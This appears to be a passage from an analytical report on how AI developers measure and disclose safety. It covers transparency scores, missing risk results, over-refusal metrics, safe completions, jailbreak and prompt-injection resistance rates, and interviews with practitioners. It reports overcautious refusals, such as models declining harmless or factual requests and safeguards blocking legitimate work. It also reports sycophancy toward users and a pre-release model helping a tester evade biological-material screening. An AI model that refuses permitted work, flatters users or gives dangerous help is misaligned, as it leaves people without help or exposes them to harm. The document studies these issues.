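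The Transparency Index uses different questions and ranks the companies differently. On its five questions about risk, Anthropic and OpenAI each score 60%, while Google and Meta each score 20%. Some of the difference comes from timing, since the Index covers one leading model per company in 2025, while Reuel and colleagues average over many years. But a company that reports at length on weapons and briefly on stereotypes will score well or badly depending on which of these topics the researchers chose to count.

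### The Transparency Index and its falling average

Wan and colleagues score each company on 100 questions, giving a point for every adequate answer. The questions cover how the company built the model, what the model can do, what risks it poses and what happens once people use it. Many are unrelated to safety tests, so the total measures general openness. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 41 in 2025.

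Much of the 17-point drop in the average score comes from a change in which companies were included. Of the four companies scored for the first time, DeepSeek received 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and the image company Midjourney 14 each. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only about six points. Seven of the nine declined, most sharply Mistral (by 37 points) and Meta (by 29), while IBM gained 31 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16.

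The test also changed. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Wan and colleagues deliberately made some questions harder. A company used to earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, and now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Even the six-point fall therefore reflects both companies disclosing less and researchers asking for more. Individual answers give the best evidence of a real decline. OpenAI named the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

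The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of its own project.

The Index reports that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) met the standard for testing risks before release and publishing the results alongside the model. Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, so at least five of them named risks without publishing results that met the standard. Seven disclosed thresholds for deciding when a risk is too high.

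A shortage of tests does not easily explain the missing risk scores, since AI21 Labs met the standard and the far larger Google did not. Wan and colleagues think that companies publish ability scores because these help sell the product, and withhold risk scores because customers who are harmed could use them in court. The researchers' own scores are consistent with these motives but cannot confirm them.

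### Do business customers get more openness?

The Index sorts companies by how they sell their models. Business-to-business companies only let other firms' software use the model for a fee, consumer companies only offer an app, and hybrids do both. The four business-to-business companies scored an average of 68, the seven hybrids 30, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, 22.5. The gap was widest on questions about how the company built the model, where the business-to-business companies earned about five times as many points as the others.

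Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on a model's risks when they build it into their own products. A bank, for example, has more use for details of the training data than someone asking a chatbot for a recipe. IBM appeals to this concern by advertising its models to businesses as safer and better governed than models trained on pirated data.

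IBM's 95 is the highest score in the history of the Index and raises the average for its group of four, but the other three still average 59, about twice the figure for hybrids. A more serious problem is that all four companies wrote their own reports, while the Index team had to search public sources for six other companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the others 25, partly because a company can disclose information in its report that it has never published before.

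The table therefore includes only companies that wrote their own. Its last column shows how detailed their release documents were on average, according to the count by Reuel and colleagues.

| Company | Business model | Index score, 2025 | Average detail at release | Releases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Business-to-business | 95 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Writer | Business-to-business | 72 | 0.14 | 1 |
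| AI21 Labs | Business-to-business | 66 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Google | Hybrid | 41 | 1.30 | 15 |
| Amazon | Business-to-business | 39 | 0.57 | 1 |
| OpenAI | Hybrid | 35 | 0.74 | 17 |
| Meta | Consumer | 31 | 1.18 | 8 |

The gap is still large in this smaller group, at 68 against 36. But Amazon, which counts as business-to-business, scores similarly to Google, OpenAI and Meta. Those four belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, while IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs do not. Membership separates high scores from low ones more clearly than business model does, but it may not be why the scores differ. The Forum's members are large companies that compete closely, and Wan and colleagues suggest that they want to avoid a very bad score but gain little from a very good one.

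The release documents suggest the opposite. Writer and AI21 Labs published almost nothing on the seven social subjects when they released their models, and IBM published less than Google or Meta. This evidence covers only four releases, and the two studies examine different things. Still, the Index's top three companies seem to have been unusually willing to answer a questionnaire, which is different from routinely publishing test results. IBM followed the format of the Index team's sample answers almost throughout.

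The scoring rules may help these companies too. Since 2025, a company has been able to earn a point by explaining that it lacks some information and naming who has it. IBM and Writer told the team that they lack data on how their customers use the models, a claim Google could not plausibly make about its own consumer app.

The Index also leaves out some of the companies that refused to take part, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere, which all sell to businesses. One company that declined told the team that this sort of transparency was inappropriate for firms focused on business customers. Demand from business customers may well encourage disclosure, but the four willing companies in the Index differ from the nine others in too many ways to isolate the effect.

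### What company researchers study

Developers also publish research papers, which give some idea of the harms their staff spend time on. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared 383 safety and reliability papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with 795 from six American universities, all dated between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers by topic, and searched titles and abstracts for words linked to particular risks.

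Company researchers increasingly concentrated on pre-release work, namely testing models and training them to behave as intended. Only 4% of company papers dealt with a group of risks seen in everyday use, including persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, and invented facts. Of these counts, this one comes closest to covering emotional dependence, since Strauss and colleagues name addictive features among the gaps.

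They blame business incentives. A company that studied how its chatbot keeps people talking might find something that reduces sales or attracts regulators. But universities, which don't sell chatbots, neglect the topic almost as much (their figure was only 6%), so commercial motives cannot be the whole explanation. Limited access to data is probably another reason, because companies hold the records of real conversations and rarely share them. Their decision not to share could itself be commercial.

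Bias research is better evidence for the commercial explanation. Strauss and colleagues found that by the end of the period they studied, only academics were still giving it attention. Academics could continue because outsiders can test for bias without a company's records. However, the study excluded system cards, so a company that tested each new model for bias and published the results only there would appear to have lost interest.

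### When silence means that nobody tested

A developer may have run a test without reporting the result, and developers publish some results only after a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without an accompanying report and published fairness results a year and a half later. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large also appeared six to eighteen months after release. About 13% of the developers' entries in Reuel and colleagues' data came from such later reports. Results published this late may come after a buyer, such as a bank, has signed a contract for the model.

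Developers could state which tests they had not run, so that readers would know whether a missing result had been withheld. Reuel and colleagues had a rule for scoring statements of this kind but found none in their dataset. Without such statements, buyers cannot tell whether a developer has anything to hide, and according to Dye's theory, silence should last under that condition.

Companies are more open about what they leave out when someone asks them. In its report for the Transparency Index, Amazon acknowledged that it does not publish the information requested in 33 of the 100 questions. Google did so for 30 and often gave a reason. Anthropic gave the same reply to 27 questions, that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property." These replies show that the companies chose not to publish, though not always that a result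 exists. They are still much more informative than a system card that skips the subject.

A published result may also be uninformative. Reuel and colleagues scored how fully a developer described its test, not how good the test was. The ten-minute mood questionnaire imagined earlier, which could hardly ever detect dependence on a chatbot, would earn full marks for detail if the company described it carefully and admitted its limits. Dependence is also not one of the seven subjects. The researchers chose these from an existing list, keeping only those a developer can examine before anyone uses the model, which rules out most effects that build up over months.

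### Which gaps look commercial

Reuel and colleagues, who also interviewed developers, think developers stopped reporting energy use because their priorities changed. They attribute the limited reporting on privacy and labor to a lack of reliable methods.

Developers could probably report the emissions from training their models. Software for estimating them is freely available, and developers reported such figures in 2022. A bank using a model cannot make the estimate itself, because it cannot find out how much electricity the training used. Google told the Transparency Index that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental effects. That is a fair reason to attach a warning to a figure, but Meta still published one. It reported 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gases for training Llama 4, which Wan and colleagues compare to the yearly electricity use of 268 American homes. A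 company might reasonably call that a small harm, but Google did not give that reason.

Companies may withhold energy figures to keep information from competitors, as well as to avoid embarrassment. Competitors can roughly estimate how much computing a model needed from the electricity used to train it, and Google says it withholds its computing figures partly to protect trade secrets. If that is the main reason, companies should be more willing to publish the energy used by an average conversation than by a training run. Some do publish the energy used by a single exchange, according to Wan and colleagues, but not the total number of exchanges, so nobody can work out the overall effect.

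Developers seem able to report on labor, as they can on energy, despite what Reuel and colleagues conclude. The psychological effects of screening violent material are hard to measure, but the company that hires the workers or pays the contractor can easily find out what they earn, how long their shifts are and which country they live in. The paper's appendix also lists three published sets of standards for judging such work, so a developer that publishes nothing about pay cannot plausibly blame the lack of a method.

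The explanation that test methods are poor fits privacy better, though imperfectly. The main worry is that a model has memorized personal details from its training data and will repeat them to a stranger. A tester can try thousands of questions and find nothing, and the next user may still get somebody's phone number, so developers have good reason to distrust a reassuring result. But outsiders contributed 162 entries on privacy, so usable, if incomplete, tests exist. Reuel and colleagues also count the copying of copyrighted text as a privacy issue. Several developers face copyright lawsuits, and publishing a measurement of how much text a model can reproduce would help the people suing them. Weak methods and legal caution could each explain the developers' silence, and the counts aren't enough to distinguish between them.

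Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that in the United States it is illegal to generate sexual images of children with AI, even to test whether a model can produce them. Organizations that run reporting hotlines cannot run this test either. The police can, but may lack the money or expertise. Developers say they either test related but lawful requests or avoid testing altogether.

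Researchers can study the mechanism using a lawful substitute. Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate pictures of blond people and of people wearing glasses, and the models could then draw blond people in glasses without having seen any. This suggests that removing illegal images from the training data may not be enough, because a model could combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography. A buyer cannot learn from this experiment how likely a particular product is to do so.

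The missing test results are therefore weak evidence of a commercial motive. Missing information about precautions is stronger evidence, because developers can lawfully compare their training images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, and can report whether they did so without showing anyone an image or helping an offender. Kale and colleagues note that developers usually describe their safeguards only in general terms, and want lawmakers to require each developer to state whether it filtered its training data.

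## How usefulness is measured beside harm

Developers publish little about data workers or energy, but the largest ones regularly report whether their models are too cautious. A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request, such as when a nurse asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller and gets the number of a suicide hotline. Customers notice this at once and complain. Over-refusal can also hurt people, so developers have both commercial and safety reasons to test for it, and the two are hard to separate.

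### Current cards side by side

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model OpenAI released in September with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* compares a model from February with Gemini 3 Pro. Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon dated October 13.

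The table groups the metrics for the two earlier models by each metric's main purpose. Some could fit in two categories, since a chatbot that leaks account data harms both the bank and its customers.

| Main purpose | Model | What the developer scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit harm | GPT-6 Astra | Whether replies and actions in difficult conversations stay within OpenAI's policies | At least as good as GPT-5.6 Sol |
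| Limit harm | GPT-6 Astra | Share of messages in long simulated conversations that break no policy on emotional reliance | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Limit harm | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Safety, by automated test | Better overall than Gemini 3 Pro |
| Be useful | GPT-6 Astra | Refusals of harmless requests, and needless or judgmental caveats | Better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 |
| Be useful | GPT-6 Astra | Quality and safety of answers for clinicians (HealthBench Professional) | 64.7 out of 100, up from 60.5 |
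| Be useful | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tone | Better overall than Gemini 3 Pro |
| Be useful | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unjustified refusals | "Low" |
| Protect the deployer | GPT-6 Astra | Resistance to hidden instructions, OpenAI's test | 99.79%, up from 96.23% |
| Protect the deployer | GPT-6 Astra | Hidden-instruction attacks that succeed within 15 attempts, outside test | 8.5%, down from 27.0% |
| Protect the deployer | GPT-6 Astra | Data leaks in simulated office work, default settings | 4.5%, down from 8.8% |

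The two results on hidden instructions seem very different, partly because they measure different things. A resistance of 99.79% means about two attacks in a thousand succeed, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used its own set of 1,810 attacks and estimated 8.5%. A bank that saw only the 99.79% figure could easily underestimate its risk.

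For the office tests, OpenAI ran its models in simulated email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Without a rule about when to ask the user for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome 18.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 3.4%. With the approval rule that users get by default, the figures were 8.0% and 3.0%. The newer model therefore cut unwanted outcomes by about four-fifths without the rule, but by only about five-eighths with it. OpenAI published both sets of figures and also reported that the rule did not reduce data leaks by the newer model (4.3% without it and 4.5% with it).

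Google DeepMind's results are harder to interpret because it reports each score as a percentage-point change from the earlier model. An improvement of one point could mean that harmful answers fell from 2% to 1% or from 30% to 29%, and a buyer would judge those two models very differently. Google DeepMind refers readers to its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for the test methods and policies behind the scores.

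The refusal test in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) consists of requests that break the company's safety policy, and a second model judges whether Grok helped or refused. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score. xAI also includes harmless requests in training to teach the model which requests to refuse and which to answer, but this test can't show whether that training worked.

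Anthropic handles the trade-off partly by releasing one model in two versions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain work in biology and cybersecurity. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic warned when it introduced this arrangement with Fable 5 that the precautions could inappropriately hinder performance, and it released Mythos 5 first to selected partners. Customers with enough standing can therefore get a model that refuses less.

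The safety sections include some material that customers wouldn't ask for. According to its table of contents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has about five pages on safe answers and over-refusal, and about fifty on whether the model follows its developers' intentions and whether they can monitor its reasoning. Some of the material in those fifty pages matters to companies that let the model act on their behalf. But OpenAI also discloses that the new model is harder to monitor than the old one, which would be odd if the card were mainly meant to help sales.

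### How over-refusal entered the safety sections

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that safety training could make the model refuse innocuous requests or hedge too much, so it also rewarded the model for answering requests known to be safe. Later that year, Meta's Llama 2 paper reported how often the model refused harmless requests. Meanwhile, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 was too cautious. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised "fewer refusals" and compared rates of mistaken refusal across its models. OpenAI's system card for o1, also from 2024, lists a score for answering harmless edge cases next to the scores for refusing harmful requests.

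The timing suggests that user complaints helped turn over-refusal, a known side effect of safety training, into a standard metric. Anthropic used the same result to sell its model and to describe the model's safety. That doesn't make the result wrong, but it means that people at these companies whose job was not safety supported measuring over-refusal.

Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025 showed that being useful and avoiding harm can conflict. A spokesperson confirmed that the model did worse than its predecessor on automated safety tests with both text and images. Google's report on the model described a tension between following instructions on sensitive topics and keeping to the company's safety policies. A product team that measured only instruction-following would have seen an improvement.

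### How testers count refusals

Testers measure over-refusal by sending a model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and counting the refusals. The best-known public collection is XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. Its 250 safe requests include a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), which a model might refuse because of the word "kill". It also has 200 unsafe requests to identify models that answer everything. Graders sort the responses into full answers, full refusals and partial refusals, in which the model hedges or answers only some of the question.

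The refusal rate depends heavily on how closely the harmless requests resemble harmful ones. A model might refuse 12% of a set designed to be confusing and almost none of ordinary customers' questions. Developers can also train for XSTest, as they can for any public test. If a developer uses a private set instead, outsiders can't check whether its "harmless" requests really are harmless.

The definition of a refusal also matters. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI looks for excessive caveats as well as outright refusals. This seems sensible, since an answer to a medical question is less helpful when it comes with four paragraphs of warnings. But a warning that one user finds tiresome may be important to another, and the developer decides in its grading rules which warnings count as excessive.

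This kind of rate also gives every refusal the same weight. Refusing to write a rude limerick counts as much as refusing to explain an eviction notice, although only the second could lead to someone losing their home. A score for refusals could account for what the user lost, much like the score Dimino and colleagues proposed for harmful answers.

### What safe completions changed

Until 2025 OpenAI mostly trained its models either to help as much as possible or to refuse outright, depending on whether its policy allowed the request. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the problem with a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building a bomb, and the wording doesn't reveal which.

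With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI began to train models based on whether the answer is safe instead of whether the request should be refused. The model should be as helpful as it can without writing anything that OpenAI's policy forbids. In biology and cybersecurity, a general answer is often safe where a detailed one would give an attacker real help.

In a made-up example, a grader scores each answer to the firework question from 0 to 1 on both safety and helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores.

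| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact specifications for igniting the charge | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| How igniters work in general, and where to find the maker's instructions | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A test that labeled the request harmful and accepted only a refusal would have failed the third answer, which is the best of the three under the newer approach. OpenAI compared the two kinds of training in controlled experiments and in its production models, and reported that the newer kind made answers both safer and more helpful.

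The main published metric, the safe completion rate, is simpler than this product. OpenAI defines it as a check that responses and actions are "not disallowed according to our safety policies." The second and third answers do equally well by that definition, so a model that refuses everything would score 100%. OpenAI therefore also plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. It reports a "Pareto improvement" for GPT-6 Astra, meaning the model got better on at least one without getting worse on the other.

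A Pareto improvement is convenient for a developer to report because nobody has to decide how many extra refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer. But the claim covers only the criteria on the chart, so a model can improve on both and still have become worse at something else.

The safe completion rate also depends on what the policy forbids. If OpenAI allowed more detail about fireworks, the rate could rise with no change to the model. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across cards, because its policies, graders and test data change over time. It reruns older models to make comparisons within a card fairer.

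Even those comparisons tend to favor the newest model. OpenAI built its current tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Two equally good models might each mishandle 10 conversations in 1,000, with no overlap. If the test consisted of the older model's 10 failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one 100%. OpenAI notes a similar effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful help. Older models score low there partly because the attacks were designed to beat them. The real improvement may still be large, and the drop in successful attacks on Gray Swan's test suggests that some of the gain is real.

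### Longer answers and better scores

How a developer measures usefulness can also determine which model ranks higher. HealthBench is a public test of how well and how safely a chatbot answers health questions. Its graders award points for each useful element in an answer, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. OpenAI corrects for this by subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding points at the same rate for answers under 2,000.

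Without the correction for answer length, the older GPT-5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra by 58.4 to 56.9. With it, GPT-6 Astra wins by 58.3 to 56.5. OpenAI argues that unnecessarily long answers are less useful to patients and clinicians, and that developers could otherwise raise their scores by making answers longer. Both points are fair, and OpenAI published both sets of scores with the average lengths. But a reader who saw only the corrected scores would not know that the ranking depended on how heavily length was penalized.

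The correction matters less on the professional version of the test, where GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 with or without it. OpenAI recommends that version because its scores have better predicted results on other tests.

### When two companies test each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Both relaxed some of the filters normally applied to their models so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

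OpenAI asked Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 factual questions without web access. They declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions on some tests. OpenAI acknowledged that this showed some awareness of what the models didn't know, but objected that so many refusals limited their usefulness. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini models declined less often and made more false statements.

Whether this counts against Claude depends on the metric. Suppose two models each get the same 100 questions. The cautious one declines 70, answers 20 correctly and gets 10 wrong, while the bolder one declines 10, answers 50 correctly and gets 40 wrong. The bolder model gives two and a half times as many correct answers and four times as many wrong ones, which would probably suit a student writing a pub quiz but probably not a pharmacist.

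Anthropic focused more on whether models would help someone with bad intentions. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons or terrorist attacks. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini. Someone who read only OpenAI's account might have thought Claude was overcautious and a little easier to trick, while someone who read Anthropic's would have been more worried about GPT-4o, which had been the standard model in ChatGPT until GPT-5 replaced it earlier that month.

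Some of this difference comes from which models each company emphasized. The two accounts agree fairly well about o3, which Anthropic judged at least as well aligned overall as its own models. Neither company chose only tests that it would win. OpenAI reported that Claude did well at obeying a deployer's instructions over a user's, and Anthropic found that almost all the models, including its own, were too eager to agree with users. The exercise shows that two capable teams acting in good faith can disagree about which model is safer because they ask different questions. It can't show whether commercial priorities influenced the choice of questions, since both companies' research interests could also explain it.

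### Two models and a missing criterion

A developer has to choose between two versions of a model and has measured how often each one answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The numbers are invented, and lower is better for both rates.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 1% | 3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 12% | 2% |
| Average of these two | 6.5 | 2.5 |
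| Conversations that foster dependence | 2% | 12% |
| Average of all three | 5.0 | 5.7 |

If the developer tests only for harmful answers and refusals and weights them equally, it releases model B. Someone who cares more about harm might give harmful answers a weight of w and refusals a weight of 1. Model A then wins if w + 12 is less than 3w + 2, which is true when w is greater than 5. The safety staff would have to persuade their colleagues that a percentage point of harmful answers is more than five times as bad as a percentage point of refusals.

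If the developer also tests for dependence and weights all three equally, it releases model A. Leaving out the dependence test is enough to change that decision, even if nobody argues about weights or hides a bad result.

With a weight of d on dependence, A is the better choice when w + 5d is greater than 5. If harmful answers and refusals count equally, a weight just over 0.8 on dependence is enough to change the decision. The omission matters here because the two models differ greatly on dependence. If both had scored 7%, leaving it out would have made no difference, so an omission from a real card is not by itself evidence that the developer released the wrong model.

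Equal weights also involve an implicit judgment about how bad one harmful answer is compared with one refusal of a harmless request. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the percentages in the table apply to real use. Model A answers 10 harmful requests and refuses 119,880 harmless ones. Model B answers 30 and refuses 19,980. Choosing A prevents 20 harmful answers but adds 99,900 refusals, about 5,000 for each harmful answer prevented. That trade is worthwhile if the harmful answers would help someone make a biological weapon, but not if they are crude jokes. Test sets of deliberately difficult requests exaggerate both rates, so nobody could do this calculation reliably from the figures on a card.

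OpenAI now tests for a form of dependence. In October 2025, months after it withdrew a version of ChatGPT for flattering users too much, it published new benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 mental health experts had helped improve the model's responses. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulates long conversations with users who try to draw the model into bad behavior, and measures the share of the model's messages that stay within policy. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships, and stricter limits apply for users under 18.

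This counts against the idea that developers never test for harms that might be good for business. It also fits the prediction that a company earning most of its revenue from flat monthly fees, as OpenAI then did, would adopt a dependence test relatively early, although the bad publicity could explain it just as well. The test is much better than the ten-minute questionnaire imagined earlier, because trouble can build up over a long exchange. It still measures what the model writes, not what happens to people. Someone could come to rely on a chatbot because it is always available and patient, even if it never writes an improper sentence.

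### Adjustments after the tests

Developers sometimes change how readily a model refuses requests shortly before releasing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak.

Outside testers prompted a similar change. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, three weeks before release. One of its tests asks the model for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous biological material. As SecureBio (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, an early version with surrounding filters switched off rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so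 ordinary users would probably never have seen the weakness.

A change like this can also affect harmless requests. A biologist working on better screening might ask questions similar to SecureBio's. An over-refusal score from before the adjustment was measured on a slightly different model from the one customers get, so the developer would have to repeat the test to know how much the extra caution increased over-refusal.

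The filters around a model block requests in addition to those the model itself refuses. OpenAI wrote in its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 that the cybersecurity safeguards for its Sol model blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It conceded that the safeguards could hinder harmless users, offered those users an easy way to retry on a less capable model, and promised to keep reducing the inconvenience. The tenfold figure does not measure how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

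A test of the model alone would miss these refusals too. OpenAI runs its safe-completion tests without the surrounding filters. This makes the tests stricter on harmful requests, because the filters would have caught some of the bad answers, but more lenient on harmless requests, because the ones the filters would have blocked aren't counted. Anthropic avoids part of this problem for its ability scores. Except where the company notes otherwise, the scores in *Claude Fable 5.2* come from the model with its safeguards on, so a safeguard that wrongly stops a task can lower a number that customers look at.

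### Does usefulness belong in a safety evaluation?

The simplest argument for measuring usefulness is that harm scores alone can't identify a good model. A model that refuses everything is perfectly harmless by xAI's test or by OpenAI's safe completion rate, but no one would want it. Without some measure of usefulness, a developer could also improve its safety results by making the model less useful.

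Refusals can themselves cause harm. Someone who has taken too many tablets and can't get a clear answer about the dose may wait too long to call a doctor. A refusal to explain an eviction notice hurts a tenant who can't afford a lawyer more than a landlord who already has a lawyer. People who keep getting refusals may also switch to a product with fewer safeguards, in which case the first developer's caution hasn't protected anyone.

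The case against counting refusals in a safety evaluation is that they already cost the developer money, so product and sales staff will push for fewer of them anyway. A customer who meets a refusal sees it immediately and can complain, cancel or switch to a competitor, while the victim of a fraud that a chatbot helped to plan usually has no idea that a chatbot was involved. Including the refusal rate in a safety evaluation therefore counts it twice, and a developer that loosened its rules to please customers could even report the result as a safety improvement. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about effort also applies, since staff who have to satisfy two measured criteria have less time for a third that nobody measures.

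But sales figures don't reflect every refusal. If a free user in distress gets no help and closes the app, the developer loses very little money, and the user probably won't write to complain. The most damaging refusals may be among those that affect sales least. So usefulness does seem to belong in a safety evaluation, provided that the developer reports it separately from harm and distinguishes refusals that leave someone without medical or legal help from those that are merely annoying. An average of the two rates, like the 2.5 and 6.5 above, hides the developer's choice of how to trade harm against usefulness, which outsiders would want to question.

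Developers don't always do what customers want either. OpenAI accepted more refusals of harmless cybersecurity requests in GPT-5.6, and Anthropic keeps some biology and cybersecurity work out of its general product, although both decisions annoy paying customers. In both cases, the feared harm would fall largely on people who aren't customers, but it would also be sudden, severe and likely to attract attention from the press and the government. Harms that build up slowly or that nobody traces back to a chatbot put much less pressure on a developer, and this difference may matter more than whether the victim is a customer.

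The cards show which criteria a developer measured and sometimes how they traded off, but rarely what would have stopped a release. OpenAI writes that it tests GPT-6 Astra to make sure its behavior meets "our safety bar," but gives no number for that bar where it describes the safe-completion tests. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* describes such results as "one part" of its decisions about safety and deployment. The other parts could include a rival's launch date or a serious worry that no test captures, and probably only the people who took part in those decisions know.

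## What people who run evaluations say in interviews and surveys

Researchers have interviewed or surveyed thousands of people who build and test AI systems. Some of these people describe the arguments behind a choice of test, and they say checks for harm usually have to fit the product's budget and launch date. It is harder to tell how often these limits lead to a criterion being dropped altogether, because the researchers usually heard about the decisions afterwards, often from staff who wanted more testing.

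### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and similar aims, so it covers much more than testing. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. Practitioners describe understaffed teams and deadlines set by the product side. Managers object when a check would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners had time only for a superficial test of bias. Practitioners at start-ups had even more trouble getting support than those at large companies.

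That count covers only papers that mention the problem, so it doesn't measure what share of companies have it. Almost any department that doesn't build the product could also complain that the product comes first. And a test can still get done even if it has a low priority.

More than 120 studies also report that practitioners lack the expertise to do the work well. Some practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what the metrics measured. Because there are only 161 studies in total, at least 81 must report both a lack of money and a lack of expertise. The two problems are therefore hard to separate, especially since a company that won't pay for testing probably won't pay for training either.

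Deng and colleagues also find progress. In studies from before 2023, developers often came across bias by accident or checked for it after an informal chat with a colleague. Some organizations told them to respond to public scandals instead of looking for problems. Later studies describe regular in-house fairness tests, specialized jobs, and documentation duties that count towards an employee's performance targets. Some teams have written guidelines on fair pay for data annotators, a subject that model cards rarely mention.

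Most of this evidence compares different people in different years, so some of the change could be due to who took part. One study avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought companies had come to treat AI ethics as more important, but this is only their impression, and Deng and colleagues warn that the new committees and reviews could become symbolic compliance. Companies can also make progress on ethics while still giving it low priority. For example, a company that had no fairness team in 2019 may now have one that gets two days to test a model before launch.

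### How teams choose a metric

For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues spoke to 33 practitioners in ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed managers from the teams, then held two workshops with each of seven teams. In the workshops, each team had to plan a test comparing how well its product worked for different groups of people.

One team was building a fraud detector for money-transfer companies. The staff responsible for catching fraud wanted a strict model, while the business side wanted one that flagged fewer clients. A team member said the dispute nearly became "a literal fight" and that the team gave in to the commercial view. The team's technical manager said the customer, meaning the money-transfer company, defines the best metric. People whose transfers the model might wrongly flag had no part in the discussion.

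Madaio and colleagues rightly present this as a case of business needs deciding the metric. But the commercial view probably helped honest customers, who weren't part of the discussion, because a less strict model flags fewer of them. It may have been worse for victims of fraud. We therefore can't reliably infer who benefited from a metric by looking at who chose it.

Teams may also choose a metric because colleagues can understand it. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on top of large language models, mostly other companies' models. A data scientist working on content moderation chose the F1 score because the team wanted one number that colleagues could understand, even if they didn't know what F1 meant.

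The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really break the rules) with recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose one filter for abusive posts has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. Both have an F1 score of 1.08 / 1.5 = 0.72. The first misses 40% of abusive posts, which is bad for the people they target, while 40% of the posts the second flags are harmless, which is bad for their writers. Managers who see only the F1 score can't tell which filter they are approving.

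Another team in the same study chose "groundedness", which measures whether a chatbot's answers are supported by documents the customer supplied. An employee said that product managers understood this criterion best and that colleagues objected to it least. Groundedness is worth measuring, but an answer copied accurately from an out-of-date document would score well.

A regulator or a safety committee might also want a simple number, so the wish for one isn't purely commercial. But it means that people outside the testing team can in effect veto metrics they find confusing. *Fairness Practices in Industry* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference among 11 practitioners from seven large companies who build recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, products or posts a user sees. They relied on intuitive metrics more than academic ones.

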